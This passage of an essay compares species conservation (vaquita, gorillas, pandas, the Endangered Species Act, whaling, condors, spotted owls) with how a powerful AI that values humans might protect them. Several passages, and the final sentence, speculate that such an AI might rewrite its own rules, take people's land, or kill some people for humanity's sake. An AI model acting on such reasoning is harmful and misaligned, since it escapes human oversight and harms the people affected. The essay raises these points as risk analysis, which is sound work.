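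The vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, lives only in the upper Gulf of California, in Mexico, and almost everyone who has heard of it knows that it is in danger. Fishers don't want to catch it, but it drowns in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh that they set for shrimp and for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia. *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* (Martinez and Morland, 2026) reports a population of around 600 in 1997 and a 2025 estimate by scientists of 7 to 10, including at least one calf.

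The vaquita has had powerful supporters. In 2015 Mexico banned most gillnets in the vaquita's habitat for two years and set aside about $70 million to compensate fishers. In 2017 the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and the billionaire Carlos Slim signed an agreement with Mexico's president to save it. The government adopted stricter rules in 2020 but never fully implemented them, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026).

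In October 2026 the Mexican government shrank the area covered by its gillnet ban by 86 percent, to 1,562 square kilometers. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife while letting fishers make a better living. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, a leading expert on the vaquita, hoped it might help, because patrols can't police a very large area and nobody had recently seen vaquitas in much of the old one. Gerardo Ceballos, a biologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, thought the government had given in to pressure and couldn't enforce the ban even in the smaller area. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the vaquita, says scientists have repeatedly seen the animals outside the one zone where anybody enforces the ban. *Día Internacional de la Vaquita Marina, nada que celebrar* (Méndez, 2026) reports that Mexico's fisheries agency has sealed all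 its information on the vaquita for 12 years, so outsiders will find it hard to check who is right.

Rojas-Bracho thinks the vaquita has a good chance if no more animals die in nets. In 2022, geneticists Jacqueline Robinson, Christopher Kyriazis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating the next 50 years for a population of about ten. The vaquita died out in 6 percent of the simulations if deaths in nets stopped completely. With so few animals, the species was much more likely to die out if protection was incomplete. It died out in 27 percent of the simulations if deaths in nets fell by 90 percent, and in 62 percent if they fell by 80 percent.

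Lack of concern does not explain this decline well. Ceballos says a very small government investment would be enough to protect the vaquita, and even a dollar from each American household would far exceed what Mexico set aside in 2015. But most of the people who value the vaquita live far away, while the cost of protecting it falls on fishing towns with few other ways to earn money. The people who value it have not found a reliable way to pay the fishers to use other nets, or to stop the traffickers, who can earn more from one totoaba than from weeks of legal fishing.

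The totoaba trade points to another danger, that people can value a species in a way that harms it. The cost of finding the last few of Clark's whales gave them some protection. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) argue in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that this protection fails when buyers want a species because it is rare. Each kill makes the remaining animals rarer and more expensive, so searching for the last ones can still be profitable. These buyers want to own or use the animal, and don't value it for its own sake.

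### Apes with the same admirers

The eastern gorilla allows an unusually clean comparison because most people couldn't tell its two subspecies apart. In 1981 researchers counted 254 mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. By 2016 there were 604. The most recent full surveys of this population and the other one, in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, together found 1,063. In 2018 IUCN moved the subspecies from Critically Endangered to Endangered. Courchamp and colleagues report that the other subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, which lives nearby in eastern Congo, declined by 77 percent in less than 20 years, to about 3,800. A later survey raised the estimate to 6,800, still well under half the number in the 1990s.

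Foreign donors care about both kinds, but the mountain gorillas have had far more guards and vets. Martha Robbins and colleagues compared gorilla groups in the Virungas between 1967 and 2008. The groups that were used to people, which rangers followed every day and vets treated for injuries, grew by about 4 percent a year, while the others shrank slightly. Rangers may have been working in safer parts of the forest to begin with, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

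This care is expensive, and tourists pay for much of it. A permit to spend an hour with gorillas in Rwanda costs $1,500. Local people have also suffered. Uganda evicted the Batwa, who had lived in the forests for generations, when it created its gorilla parks in 1991, and more than 200 rangers have died protecting Congo's Virunga park. Grauer's gorillas drew far fewer tourists, and during Congo's wars armed groups and miners moved into their forests and hunted them for food. So how the gorillas fared depended less on how much people liked them than on whether someone could afford to keep guards in the forest. An agent with no interest in tourism would have lacked one of the main reasons to pay for those guards.

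The Tapanuli orangutan has had less help. Biologists recognized it as a separate species only in 2017, and there are fewer than 800, all in the Batang Toru forest in Sumatra, Indonesia. Scientists and campaigners around the world opposed a hydroelectric dam there, and in 2019 the Bank of China said it would review its funding for the project. Stopping the dam would have left Indonesia with less electricity, and the government let it and a nearby gold mine go ahead. Females usually give birth only once every six to nine years. Erik Meijaard and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the species will die out if more than 1 percent of its adults are lost each year, and 1 percent is fewer than eight animals.

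In November 2025 a cyclone set off landslides that probably killed several dozen of the orangutans, and floods that killed more than a thousand people in Sumatra. Two months later the government announced that it was revoking the permits of 28 companies that it blamed for environmental damage. These included the companies behind the dam and the mine, whose permits it hadn't revoked despite years of concern for the orangutans.

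Chimpanzees, the animals in Musk's argument, still far outnumber every other African ape except the western lowland gorilla. But Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues found in 2017 that the number of western chimpanzees, one of the subspecies, had fallen by about 80 percent between 1990 and 2014. Few people wanted this decline, and many were glad throughout it that chimpanzees existed.

### Steep forests for pandas

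The giant panda is probably the best evidence that being liked can protect a species. China's surveys found 1,114 wild pandas in the 1980s and 1,864 by 2014, and IUCN moved the species from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2016. The Chinese government values pandas as a national symbol, lends them to foreign zoos for large fees and punishes poachers severely. It has also protected their land. Courchamp and colleagues report that 62 percent of the panda's remaining range is in reserves, compared with 36 percent of the tiger's.

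Pandas were also lucky to live in steep mountain forests that make poor farmland. In 1998, after floods on the Yangtze killed thousands of people, China banned logging in many of these forests because bare slopes make floods worse. Loggers lost their jobs, and the state paid for replanting. In 2018 Fuwen Wei and colleagues estimated that panda reserves provide water, timber and other benefits worth 10 to 27 times what the reserves cost to run. A government that didn't care about pandas might therefore have protected the same forests.

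Other animals in the panda reserves did not do as well. Sheng Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that leopards had disappeared from 81 percent of the reserves where they once lived, and dholes, a kind of wild dog, from 95 percent. The panda is safer than it was, but it has recovered on less than 1 percent of the land where it used to live, so its population is closer to the dozen newts in a tank than the word "recovery" suggests.

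### Compared with doing nothing

Concern for a species may have slowed its decline even if it didn't stop it. To judge whether concern helped, we should compare what happened to the species with what would have happened if nobody had tried to help. Two groups of researchers have attempted this comparison.

For *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Friederike Bolam and colleagues picked out species that had been close to extinction and asked experts how likely each would have been to die out without conservation. The experts answered separately, saw one another's anonymous answers, and could then revise their own. The team estimated that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993. Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species died out or probably did. Without conservation, the number would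 have been 43 to 63, roughly three to four times as many.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, and experts who work to save species may be inclined to think their work matters. Still, only a very large bias would bring the number close to zero. Bolam and colleagues also warn that many of the rescued species are still in serious danger, so conservation may have postponed some of these extinctions rather than prevented them.

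In *The positive impact of conservation action* (Science, 2024), Penny Langhammer and colleagues collected 186 studies with 665 comparisons between places or periods with a conservation measure and similar ones without it. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the measure either improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. Removing invasive animals, restoring habitat and creating protected areas were among the measures that worked well. One of the failures was a fishing ban off Australia, which reduced the number of seahorses because the fish that eat them recovered.

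Researchers may be more likely to study and publish projects that went well, so two thirds could be too high. The figure is also an average over actions that somebody decided to take. Guenard and colleagues found that most threatened species get no dedicated funding, so the "doing nothing" side of the comparison describes what actually happens to them.

The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, was once extinct in the wild, but more than 1,200 adults now live there, according to Nitnaware, in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. Its return shows how much determined people can do. Caring about a species seems to help it when people do competent work on the actual threat. Some species get that help, and the global figures give an idea of how many others do not.

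### Fifty thousand threatened species

The Red List now includes 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to *Alarmantni podaci na Crvenoj listi* (2026). They include freshwater snails, emperor penguins and Atlantic salmon. The July 2026 update also confirmed that five marsupials had gone extinct, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026).

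Much of this increase, like earlier ones, comes from assessing more species. IUCN had assessed about 142,600 species in 2021 and 175,909 by July 2026, and the threatened share was 28 percent both times. Detecting a decline requires following the same species over time, as the Red List Index does. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) lists that index among several measures, all showing decline, and puts the rate of recorded extinctions at at least 100 times the rate before humans.

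WWF reports an average decline of 73 percent in monitored populations of vertebrates between 1970 and 2022. As Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, this figure averages the rates of change of 35,803 populations. Many people misread it as a loss of 73 percent of the world's wild animals. Before some weighting for region and type of animal, a population of 50 frogs can count as much as one of 50,000. The index also uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together instead of adding them. If one population falls from 100 animals to 1 and another grows from 100 to 199, the total is still 200, but the geometric mean of the two changes is a decline of 86 percent.

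So a few collapses can dominate the result. Brian Leung and colleagues showed in 2020 that fewer than 3 percent of the populations accounted for the entire average decline in an earlier version of the index, and that without them the average rose slightly. In 2024 Anna Toszogyova and colleagues found other ways the calculation exaggerates the decline, such as how it handles populations that fall to zero. The reported decline also grew from 69 percent in the 2022 report to 73 percent in the 2024 report mainly because the team had added and removed populations, which changed the whole trend line since 1970.

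The simpler count in Ritchie's article is more useful for judging how being valued affects a species. Somebody cared enough about each population in the index to count it, often repeatedly, yet 50 percent were declining. Another 43 percent were growing and 7 percent were stable.

In 2022 nearly all governments also agreed to the Kunming-Montreal framework, a set of 23 targets for 2030, one of which is to stop humans from driving threatened species extinct. In October 2026 they met in Yerevan, Armenia, to review their progress for the first time. A UN report prepared for the meeting found that they were behind on 22 of the 23 targets.

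*COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that 70 percent of countries had addressed at least half of what the extinction target requires, 36 percent of the relevant national targets were on track or achieved, and the world had made 0 percent of the required progress by the key indicators. The last figure is partly due to the short period, since rare animals can't recover in four years, and to poor data in many countries. But countries had also fallen well short in both their commitments and their actions. Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (2026) finds that countries' plans are less ambitious than the global targets, and that countries then do less than their plans require.

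The targets that environment ministries can't reach alone, such as cutting harmful subsidies, are the furthest behind, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). The UN Biodiversity Conference ended with the Yerevan Pathway, a plan to speed up progress, and nearly $2 billion in new funding, including $500 million for species recovery (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)). Eco-Business' *COP17* was more critical, reporting few concrete steps against the causes of the losses.

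### Would a richer protector do better?

War, poverty and the difficulty of coordination can explain much of this record. Congo was at war, Mexican fishers needed the money, and nearly 200 governments had to agree with one another. A single powerful AI would be rich, could coordinate its own actions and might find a way to catch shrimp without drowning porpoises. If poverty and disorganization are what stop humans from protecting the animals they value, an AI that valued humans could do far better at protecting them.

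There is good evidence that conservation spending helps. In a 2017 study of 109 countries, Anthony Waldron and colleagues estimated that it had reduced biodiversity loss by a median of 29 percent per country between 1996 and 2008. In the same model, economic and agricultural growth increased the losses. A country that gets richer can afford more rangers but also tends to build more roads, so whether its losses rise or fall depends on how much of the new money goes to conservation.

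Economists have looked for a level of wealth at which the damage starts to reverse, as it often has with air pollution. In 2003, Simon Dietz and Neil Adger found no such level for species loss in tropical countries, although richer countries did protect more land. Other studies have found one for some groups of animals. Even if it exists, it may come too late, because a country that has become rich can clean its air but can't bring back species it has already lost.

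Poor countries also do more to conserve large animals than the argument from poverty would suggest. In 2017 Peter Lindsey and colleagues scored 152 countries on how much of its land each country's large animals occupy, how much of that land the country protects and what share of its income it spends on conservation. Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania scored highest, ahead of every rich country. The score favors countries that still have elephants and lions, and tourism gives those countries a reason to keep them. But rich countries have fewer large animals partly because they killed them off earlier, and many have been slow to reintroduce them.

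Europe is the strongest counterexample. It is rich, its governments coordinate closely, and large animals are returning. It had at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58 percent more than a decade earlier. The Iberian lynx population in Spain and Portugal has grown from fewer than 100 around 2002 to more than 2,000 now. Beavers, bison and brown bears have increased too. These recoveries are partly due to legal protection and money for reintroductions, and partly due to many farmers leaving the hills for the cities, which made the land that wolves needed cheap.

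Europe's wealth has done much less for species that live on valuable land. Stanislas Rigal and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of farmland birds fell by 57 percent between 1980 and 2016, mainly because of intensive farming, with its pesticides and fertilizers. Europeans like skylarks at least as much as wolves, and they could afford to leave them some weedy fields. But that would mean giving up part of the harvest on some of the best farmland in the world, which they mostly have not done.

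Even the protection of wolves depends on how much damage they do. They kill about 56,000 farm animals a year in the EU, and governments pay some €17 million in compensation, which they can easily afford. In 2025 the EU nevertheless lowered the wolf's legal status from "strictly protected" to "protected", which makes it easier for member countries to allow hunting. The change does not put wolves in danger of extinction, but it weakened their protection once there were enough of them to be a nuisance.

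Rich countries also cause losses that don't appear in their own wildlife counts. Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove measured some of these losses in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, published in Nature in 2025. They combined maps of forest clearance between 2001 and 2015 with trade records linking crops and timber from that land to the countries that consumed them, then calculated how much habitat each of 7,593 forest species had lost because of demand from 24 developed countries. On average, these countries destroyed 15 times as much habitat abroad as at home, and together they caused 13.3 percent of the species' total habitat loss.

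The factor of 15 is high partly because many rich countries had cleared their own forests long before 2001. Rich consumers are not the main culprits, since they account for 13.3 percent of the loss and most of the rest has other causes, including demand from the countries where the forests stood. But their share is hard to blame on poverty. People who would never vote to clear a forest near home buy beef, soy and palm oil without knowing which forest they came from. Developed countries have also given less help than they promised, and in October 2026 they were "far short" of the UN's targets for nature finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17 Yerevan*.

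A very capable AI could trace every supply chain, so it would have less excuse for not knowing what harm it caused. It could also make protection easier, for instance by growing more food on less land. Humans would be safer if it left the spared land to them. But if it found a more valuable use for that land, they would be in the same position as Europe's skylarks, which live among rich people who like them but who can earn more by using the land to grow wheat.

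## Protection by rule instead of by weighing costs

Europe's skylarks go unprotected because each farmer compares a strip of wheat with a few birds, and the wheat is worth more. A rule against plowing that strip would take the decision away from the farmer. Likewise, a law against harming newts would protect the ones in the farmer's pond whether wheat would bring in $300 or $30,000, as long as people obeyed the law and kept it in force.

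The best-known law of this kind is the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. It protects a species in three steps.

The first is listing, where officials decide whether a species is in danger of extinction, or likely to be soon, based only on the scientific evidence. An animal that lives on top of an oil field should have the same chance of being listed as one that lives in a desert. Costs do count when officials map the species' "critical habitat", and they can leave out a valuable area unless that would cause the species to die out.

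The second step is a ban on "take", which applies to everyone, including private landowners. The ban covers harassing or harming a listed animal as well as hunting, trapping or killing one, according to *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026). Since 1982, landowners have been able to get a permit for accidental harm if they agree to limit it.

The third step applies to anything the federal government builds, funds or licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains how it works. An agency whose project may affect a listed species has to consult government biologists. If the biologists conclude that the project is likely to jeopardize the species' survival, they look for an alternative that wouldn't. If there isn't one, the agency can't go ahead without an exemption.

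In practice, the Fish and Wildlife Service's biologists almost never stop a project. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined more than 88,000 of the agency's consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found that none had stopped a project or forced major changes because of a finding that it would jeopardize a species. Agencies may design their projects to avoid such a finding, or the biologists may be reluctant to make one.

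### A three-inch fish

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier discovered a fish there, about three inches long, that was later named the snail darter. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later, and in 1975 the government listed the fish as endangered. As far as anyone knew, it lived only in the stretch of river that the dam would turn into a lake.

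Hiram Hill, a law student, and his professor, Zygmunt Plater, sued to stop the dam. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the fish, but he refused to stop a project so close to completion. An appeals court overruled him. Congress, meanwhile, kept approving money for the dam.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the fish. The Act told agencies to make sure that their actions didn't jeopardize a listed species, and it made no exception for projects already under way. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that it might seem curious to abandon a nearly finished dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, to save a small fish. He concluded, however, that Congress had meant to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost". Congress had called the value of endangered species "incalculable", and Burger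 did not see how a court could weigh that against a sum of money. He added that the Court had no power to do so.

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought that Congress could not have intended such an absurd result and predicted that it would change the law, which it did within months. The 1978 amendments created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", a group of senior officials who can exempt a project even if a species may die out. Before exempting a project, the committee ordinarily has to find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation.

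The committee considered the dam in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it. A comparison of costs had now protected the fish, as the earlier rule that ignored costs had done. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that although the dam was 95 percent complete, its benefits would not justify even the cost of finishing it.

But members of Congress from Tennessee added a clause to a spending bill ordering TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Act. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and the lake began to fill two months later.

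The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to another river and later found others elsewhere. The government took it off the list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near and colleagues concluded that it had always been an eastern population of the stargazing darter rather than a separate species.

### Fifty-one whales and an oil field

The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years. One, in 1979, was for a dam in Wyoming that threatened the whooping crane's habitat downstream. The other, in 1992, was for logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lives, and the government abandoned that exemption after a court challenge.

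According to WorkBoat, a trade magazine, the committee met for 15 minutes on March 31, 2026, and exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The species most at risk is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. Government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In 2025 they found that without precautions, mainly against ships hitting the whales, the oil industry could jeopardize the species' survival.

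The Endangered Species Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. In its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the committee treats this clause as overriding the usual tests, so this time it did not have to weigh competing interests. The clause is a second rule in the Act that excludes such weighing, and this one works against the species.

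Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the country was at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*). The environmental law group Earthjustice replied in its lawsuit against the exemption that the government and the oil industry had themselves recently told courts that the existing system worked. Dave Owen, a law professor quoted in Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Take Trump Administration's 'God Squad' to Court*, noted that companies had drilled in the Gulf throughout the Act's history without needing an exemption.

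The whales still have some protection because the order keeps the precautions that were already part of the government's drilling program. But in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, the lawyers Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) advise oil companies that nobody can now enforce the extra measures the Endangered Species Act had required. They also warn that the Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law with no exemption committee, still applies. The exemption covers leases issued through 2029, and a lease can last 40 years, so the exemption could still be in force in the late 2060s.

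The courts have done little to help the whales so far. In June 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed a suit over the 2025 scientific findings because the exemption had made those findings irrelevant. Several groups, including the environmental organization NRDC, have challenged the exemption itself. The US Department of Justice (2026) asked a trial court to dismiss one of these cases, arguing that only appeals courts can hear such challenges. In November a court ended a fourth lawsuit against Gulf drilling, according to WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026).

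### What counts as harm

The government has also narrowed the ban on take without any change to the Act. For decades, federal regulations defined "harm" to include destroying habitat in a way that killed or injured animals, for example by leaving them nowhere to breed. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995. The Trump administration proposed dropping it in April 2025, and the rule that removed it took effect on September 14, 2026.

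Officials called the old definition an intrusion on private property and said they were restoring the law's original meaning, according to NPR's *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that gave agencies less freedom to interpret laws. Companies can now drill, mine or log in the habitat of listed animals as long as they don't kill or injure the animals themselves.

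Bittel, writing for the NRDC, says that destroying habitat is now permissible, and compares spearing the last fish of a species with bulldozing their pond. But burying the fish would kill them directly, which is presumably still illegal. A better example is a farmer who drains a pond in autumn, when the adult newts are on land, leaving them unhurt but with nowhere to breed in spring. Federal agencies must still avoid destroying critical habitat (Jones, 2026, *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection*), but that duty doesn't apply to a farmer who needs no federal permit or money.

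### How listed species have fared

The NRDC credits the Act with saving 99 percent of listed species from extinction. Bittel's own figures, 32 extinctions among about 1,700 species, imply a little over 98 percent. Many of the lost species had probably disappeared before the law could help them. In 2019 Noah Greenwald and colleagues counted 26 species that had gone extinct or possibly gone extinct after the government protected them, and another 71 that were last seen before they were protected.

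A high survival rate doesn't show that the Endangered Species Act is responsible, since most endangered species would survive a few decades without it. Greenwald and colleagues estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. The estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly unprotected species die out. The team also worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which often sues to enforce the Act. Even if the Act prevented far fewer extinctions, it could still have made a large difference.

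Critics point out that few species recover. By 2022 only 54, about 3 percent, had recovered enough to leave the list. That year, Erich Eberhard, David Wilcove and Andrew Dobson replied that the government acts too late and spends too little. Most species had very small populations by the time they got protection, often after years of waiting, and funding per species had fallen by almost half since 1985.

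In a 2007 study, Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina tested how much the money matters by comparing listed species with similar unlisted ones. Listed species that received substantial funding tended to improve, but those that received little did worse, on average, than if the government had not listed them. One possible reason is that landowners remove habitat before the restrictions reach them. In North Carolina, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that forest owners cut their pines earlier when red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby, because the birds nest in old trees.

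The Act forbids people to harm a species, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to rescue it. Not building a dam would have been enough to protect the snail darter. Many other species need people to control predators, burn undergrowth or breed animals in captivity, perhaps forever. In 2010 Michael Scott and colleagues estimated that 84 percent of the listed species with recovery plans would need such help even after their numbers had recovered. These species still depend on budgets that give more money to salmon than to skinks.

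### The ban on whaling

A ban should work better when the main threat is deliberate killing. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member countries. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all limits for commercial whaling to zero from 1986.

Several whale species have recovered dramatically, but only partly because of the 1982 vote. The commission or earlier treaties had banned hunting many of the most depleted species long before then.

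| Whale | Ban on commercial hunting | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic right whale | 1935 | About 380 today |
| Gray whale, eastern North Pacific | By 1946 | About 27,000 in 2016, about 13,000 in 2025 |
| Humpback, western South Atlantic | 1963 | From about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000 |
| Antarctic blue whale | 1960s | From about 360 in 1973 to about 2,300 in 1998, around 1% of the original number |

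The right whale has been protected the longest but is doing worst, because ships hit it and fishing gear entangles it. The gray whale recovered and then lost half its numbers, probably because its food in the Arctic became scarcer.

The general ban mainly helped the whales that fleets had still been allowed to hunt, especially the small and numerous minke. It was also easier to enforce than the earlier bans. Soviet fleets failed to report nearly 180,000 of the whales they killed after the Second World War, including many from protected species. A ship could hide a humpback among its permitted catch while some whaling was legal, but under a general ban a factory ship has no lawful reason to be hunting.

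The ban passed largely because the market had declined. In the 1960s whalers killed up to about 80,000 whales a year. By 1980 they were killing fewer than 20,000, because whales had become scarce and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. Britain, the Netherlands and the United States had given up whaling before the vote, and most of the countries that voted for the ban had no whalers left to compensate.

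The countries that still had a market found ways around the ban. Members can opt out of a decision by objecting in time, and Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Norway has hunted minke whales commercially under its objection since 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but kept killing whales under permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic program didn't qualify as research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Iceland left in 1992 and came back ten years later on condition that the ban would not bind it.

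Today, demand limits these hunts at least as much as law does. In 2023 Norwegian whalers killed about 500 minke whales, half of what their government allowed.

Yet the ban also protected whales that weighing costs might not have protected. Minke whales number in the hundreds of thousands, and the commission's scientists worked out a cautious formula for hunting some of them without endangering the rest. The commission accepted the formula in principle but never used it to set a quota. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest in 1993.

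### Unless the cost is too high

An absolute rule can require a large sacrifice for a small benefit, as Powell thought it had in Tennessee. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, proposed a less rigid rule called the safe minimum standard, under which society should keep enough of each species and its habitat to avoid an irreversible decline. He expected this to be cheap in most cases if people acted early. In 1978 his former student Richard Bishop added the condition for which the idea is now known, that society should meet the standard unless the cost is unacceptably high.

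Under a rule, the agent protects the species without first asking whether it is worth more than it costs to keep. Suppose the neighbor owns the pond and keeps the newts unless doing so costs her more than $5,000 a year. If she gives up $300 a year by not growing wheat there, the newts have a safety margin of $4,700. That margin stays the same if she reads a discouraging article about newts and cares about them a little less.

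Bishop first defended the standard as a way to avoid the worst possible loss. Suppose a crop disease might arrive and do $9,000 of damage, and only a chemical in the newts can prevent the damage. Keeping the pond costs $6,000 whatever happens. Draining it costs nothing if the disease never arrives and $9,000 if it does. Someone who wants to avoid the worst loss keeps the pond, even if the chance of disease is only one in a hundred.

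In 1991, however, Richard Ready and Bishop showed that the same reasoning can work against the newts. Suppose the disease has already arrived, and the newts may contain the cure. Draining the pond leaves her with the $9,000 loss. If she keeps it and the newts turn out to be useless, she loses $15,000. To avoid the worst loss, she should now drain the pond. So besides caution, the standard requires a judgment that causing an extinction is worse than an ordinary loss, and somebody has to decide what cost is unacceptable.

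### Who can change the rule

Protecting a species by rule instead of by weighing costs makes its safety depend less on prices and on how much its owner cares, and more on how hard the rule is to change. Lifting the whaling ban takes three quarters of the votes cast, the same majority needed to pass it. The original text called for a review by 1990, but catch limits stay at zero unless members agree to change them, and whaling countries have never had enough votes. In 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to bring back commercial whaling.

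American species have less protection of this kind. Congress needed only an ordinary majority to have the Tellico Dam finished. One official's finding obliged the committee to exempt the Gulf, and two government departments redefined "harm" without a vote in Congress. House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore protection in the Gulf (Wyner, 2026, *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species in the Gulf*), but the bill would also need a majority to pass.

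People have more reason to change a rule when it keeps them from something valuable. But a rule can last for years even as obeying it requires them to give up more, and during that time it protects animals that their owners would otherwise have sacrificed for something else.

A powerful AI might refuse to harm humans whatever it could gain, much as most people wouldn't consider murdering a neighbor for his house. Rising land prices would then not threaten humans. But if the AI could revise its own rules, it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement, and humans might have no court to appeal to. Their protection would also depend on what the AI counted as harm. An AI that would never injure a person might still take the fields that people live on, like the farmer who waits until the newts have left the pond before destroying it.

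## What exactly gets protected: individuals, a population, or a way of life

If the farmer drained the pond, the newts could still survive if a collector raised them in tanks. The collector and a neighbor who hated the tanks could both sincerely value newts for their own sake. In California, people who loved the same bird fought over a similar choice for about twenty years.

### The last wild condor

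On Easter Sunday 1987, biologists northwest of Los Angeles left out a stillborn calf and fired a net over the last wild California condor when he came to eat it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s Last Condor in Wild Captured*, the seven-year-old male had hatched on a cliff near Saugus. The biologists took him to join 26 others in captivity, where they hoped the birds would breed.

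*Biography of a "Feathered Pig"* (Alagona, 2004) describes the dispute that led up to this. Carl Koford, the leading condor expert of the mid-twentieth century, thought a caged condor "uninspiring, pitiful, and ugly". The conservationist David Brower said that a condor was only 5 percent bones, blood and feathers, and that the rest was habitat. He compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs". Some opponents of captivity thought the birds should be left alone even if they died out.

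Noel Snyder, who led the government's recovery team, argued that leaving the wild condors alone would kill them. They had plenty of empty habitat but were dying of poison, including lead from bullets in the carcasses they ate. In the winter of 1984–85, six adults died, 40 percent of the wild flock, and only one breeding pair remained. The National Audubon Society still sued to keep a few birds in the wild. Activists from the Chumash, a Native people of the California coast, wrote that their religion would suffer irreparable damage if no condors lived free.

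If the aim was to keep the species in existence, Snyder was almost certainly right. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026) counts 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 of them in the wild. BenitoLink, a local news site, gives a total of 596 for 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild* that the program released seven more near the California-Oregon border in October 2026.

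Wild condors still depend on people. In 2025, 16 chicks left their nests in the wild and 22 wild condors died, so the wild population would have shrunk if the program hadn't released 46 birds from captivity. Lead accounts for half of the deaths with a known cause since releases began in 1992.

The released condors do not live as condors did before, and the program saved the population partly by replacing what its members knew. Young condors learn from older ones, and for five years there were no wild adults to learn from. Keepers raised chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors, then trained the birds to fear people. In one exercise, a person stepped into view and a group of biologists rushed at the bird and turned it upside down. The pens had mock power lines that gave mild shocks. After releasing the birds, managers kept them near safe sites by putting out dead livestock, which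 Alagona calls a "carcass leash".

The quarrel ended soon after the last capture, because both sides now wanted to put condors back in the wild. The biologists saw captivity as a temporary refuge, and the male they netted in 1987 returned to the wild in 2002. A protector who cared only that condors existed could have stopped once the zoo flock was large enough, without paying for the puppets used to raise chicks for release.

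### Shooting one owl to save another

Protecting one species sometimes involves killing members of another. The northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests on the Pacific coast, is losing its territory to the barred owl, a larger and more aggressive relative that spread from eastern North America during the twentieth century. To protect the spotted owl, the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan in August 2024 that lets trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California.

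There is good evidence that shooting barred owls would help spotted owls. In an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021, shooters killed 2,485 barred owls in parts of five areas and left the other parts alone. Spotted owls declined by 0.2 percent a year where barred owls were shot and by 12.1 percent a year where they weren't.

Animal welfare groups sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel it. The plan permits the killing but doesn't fund it, so the number of owls killed could be far below 450,000.

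Two people who both care about owls for their own sake could disagree about the plan. Someone who values species has a strong case for it, because it might keep the northern spotted owl from disappearing and in any year would kill less than half a percent of North America's barred owls, a species in no danger. Someone who values individual owls could object that it would kill up to 450,000 birds to help a few thousand, and that being shot is presumably as bad for a barred owl as for a spotted owl.

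Although humans usually compare themselves to the protected spotted owls, an AI that valued humanity as a species could also kill some people, as wildlife managers kill barred owls, if it thought that the rest would last longer without them.

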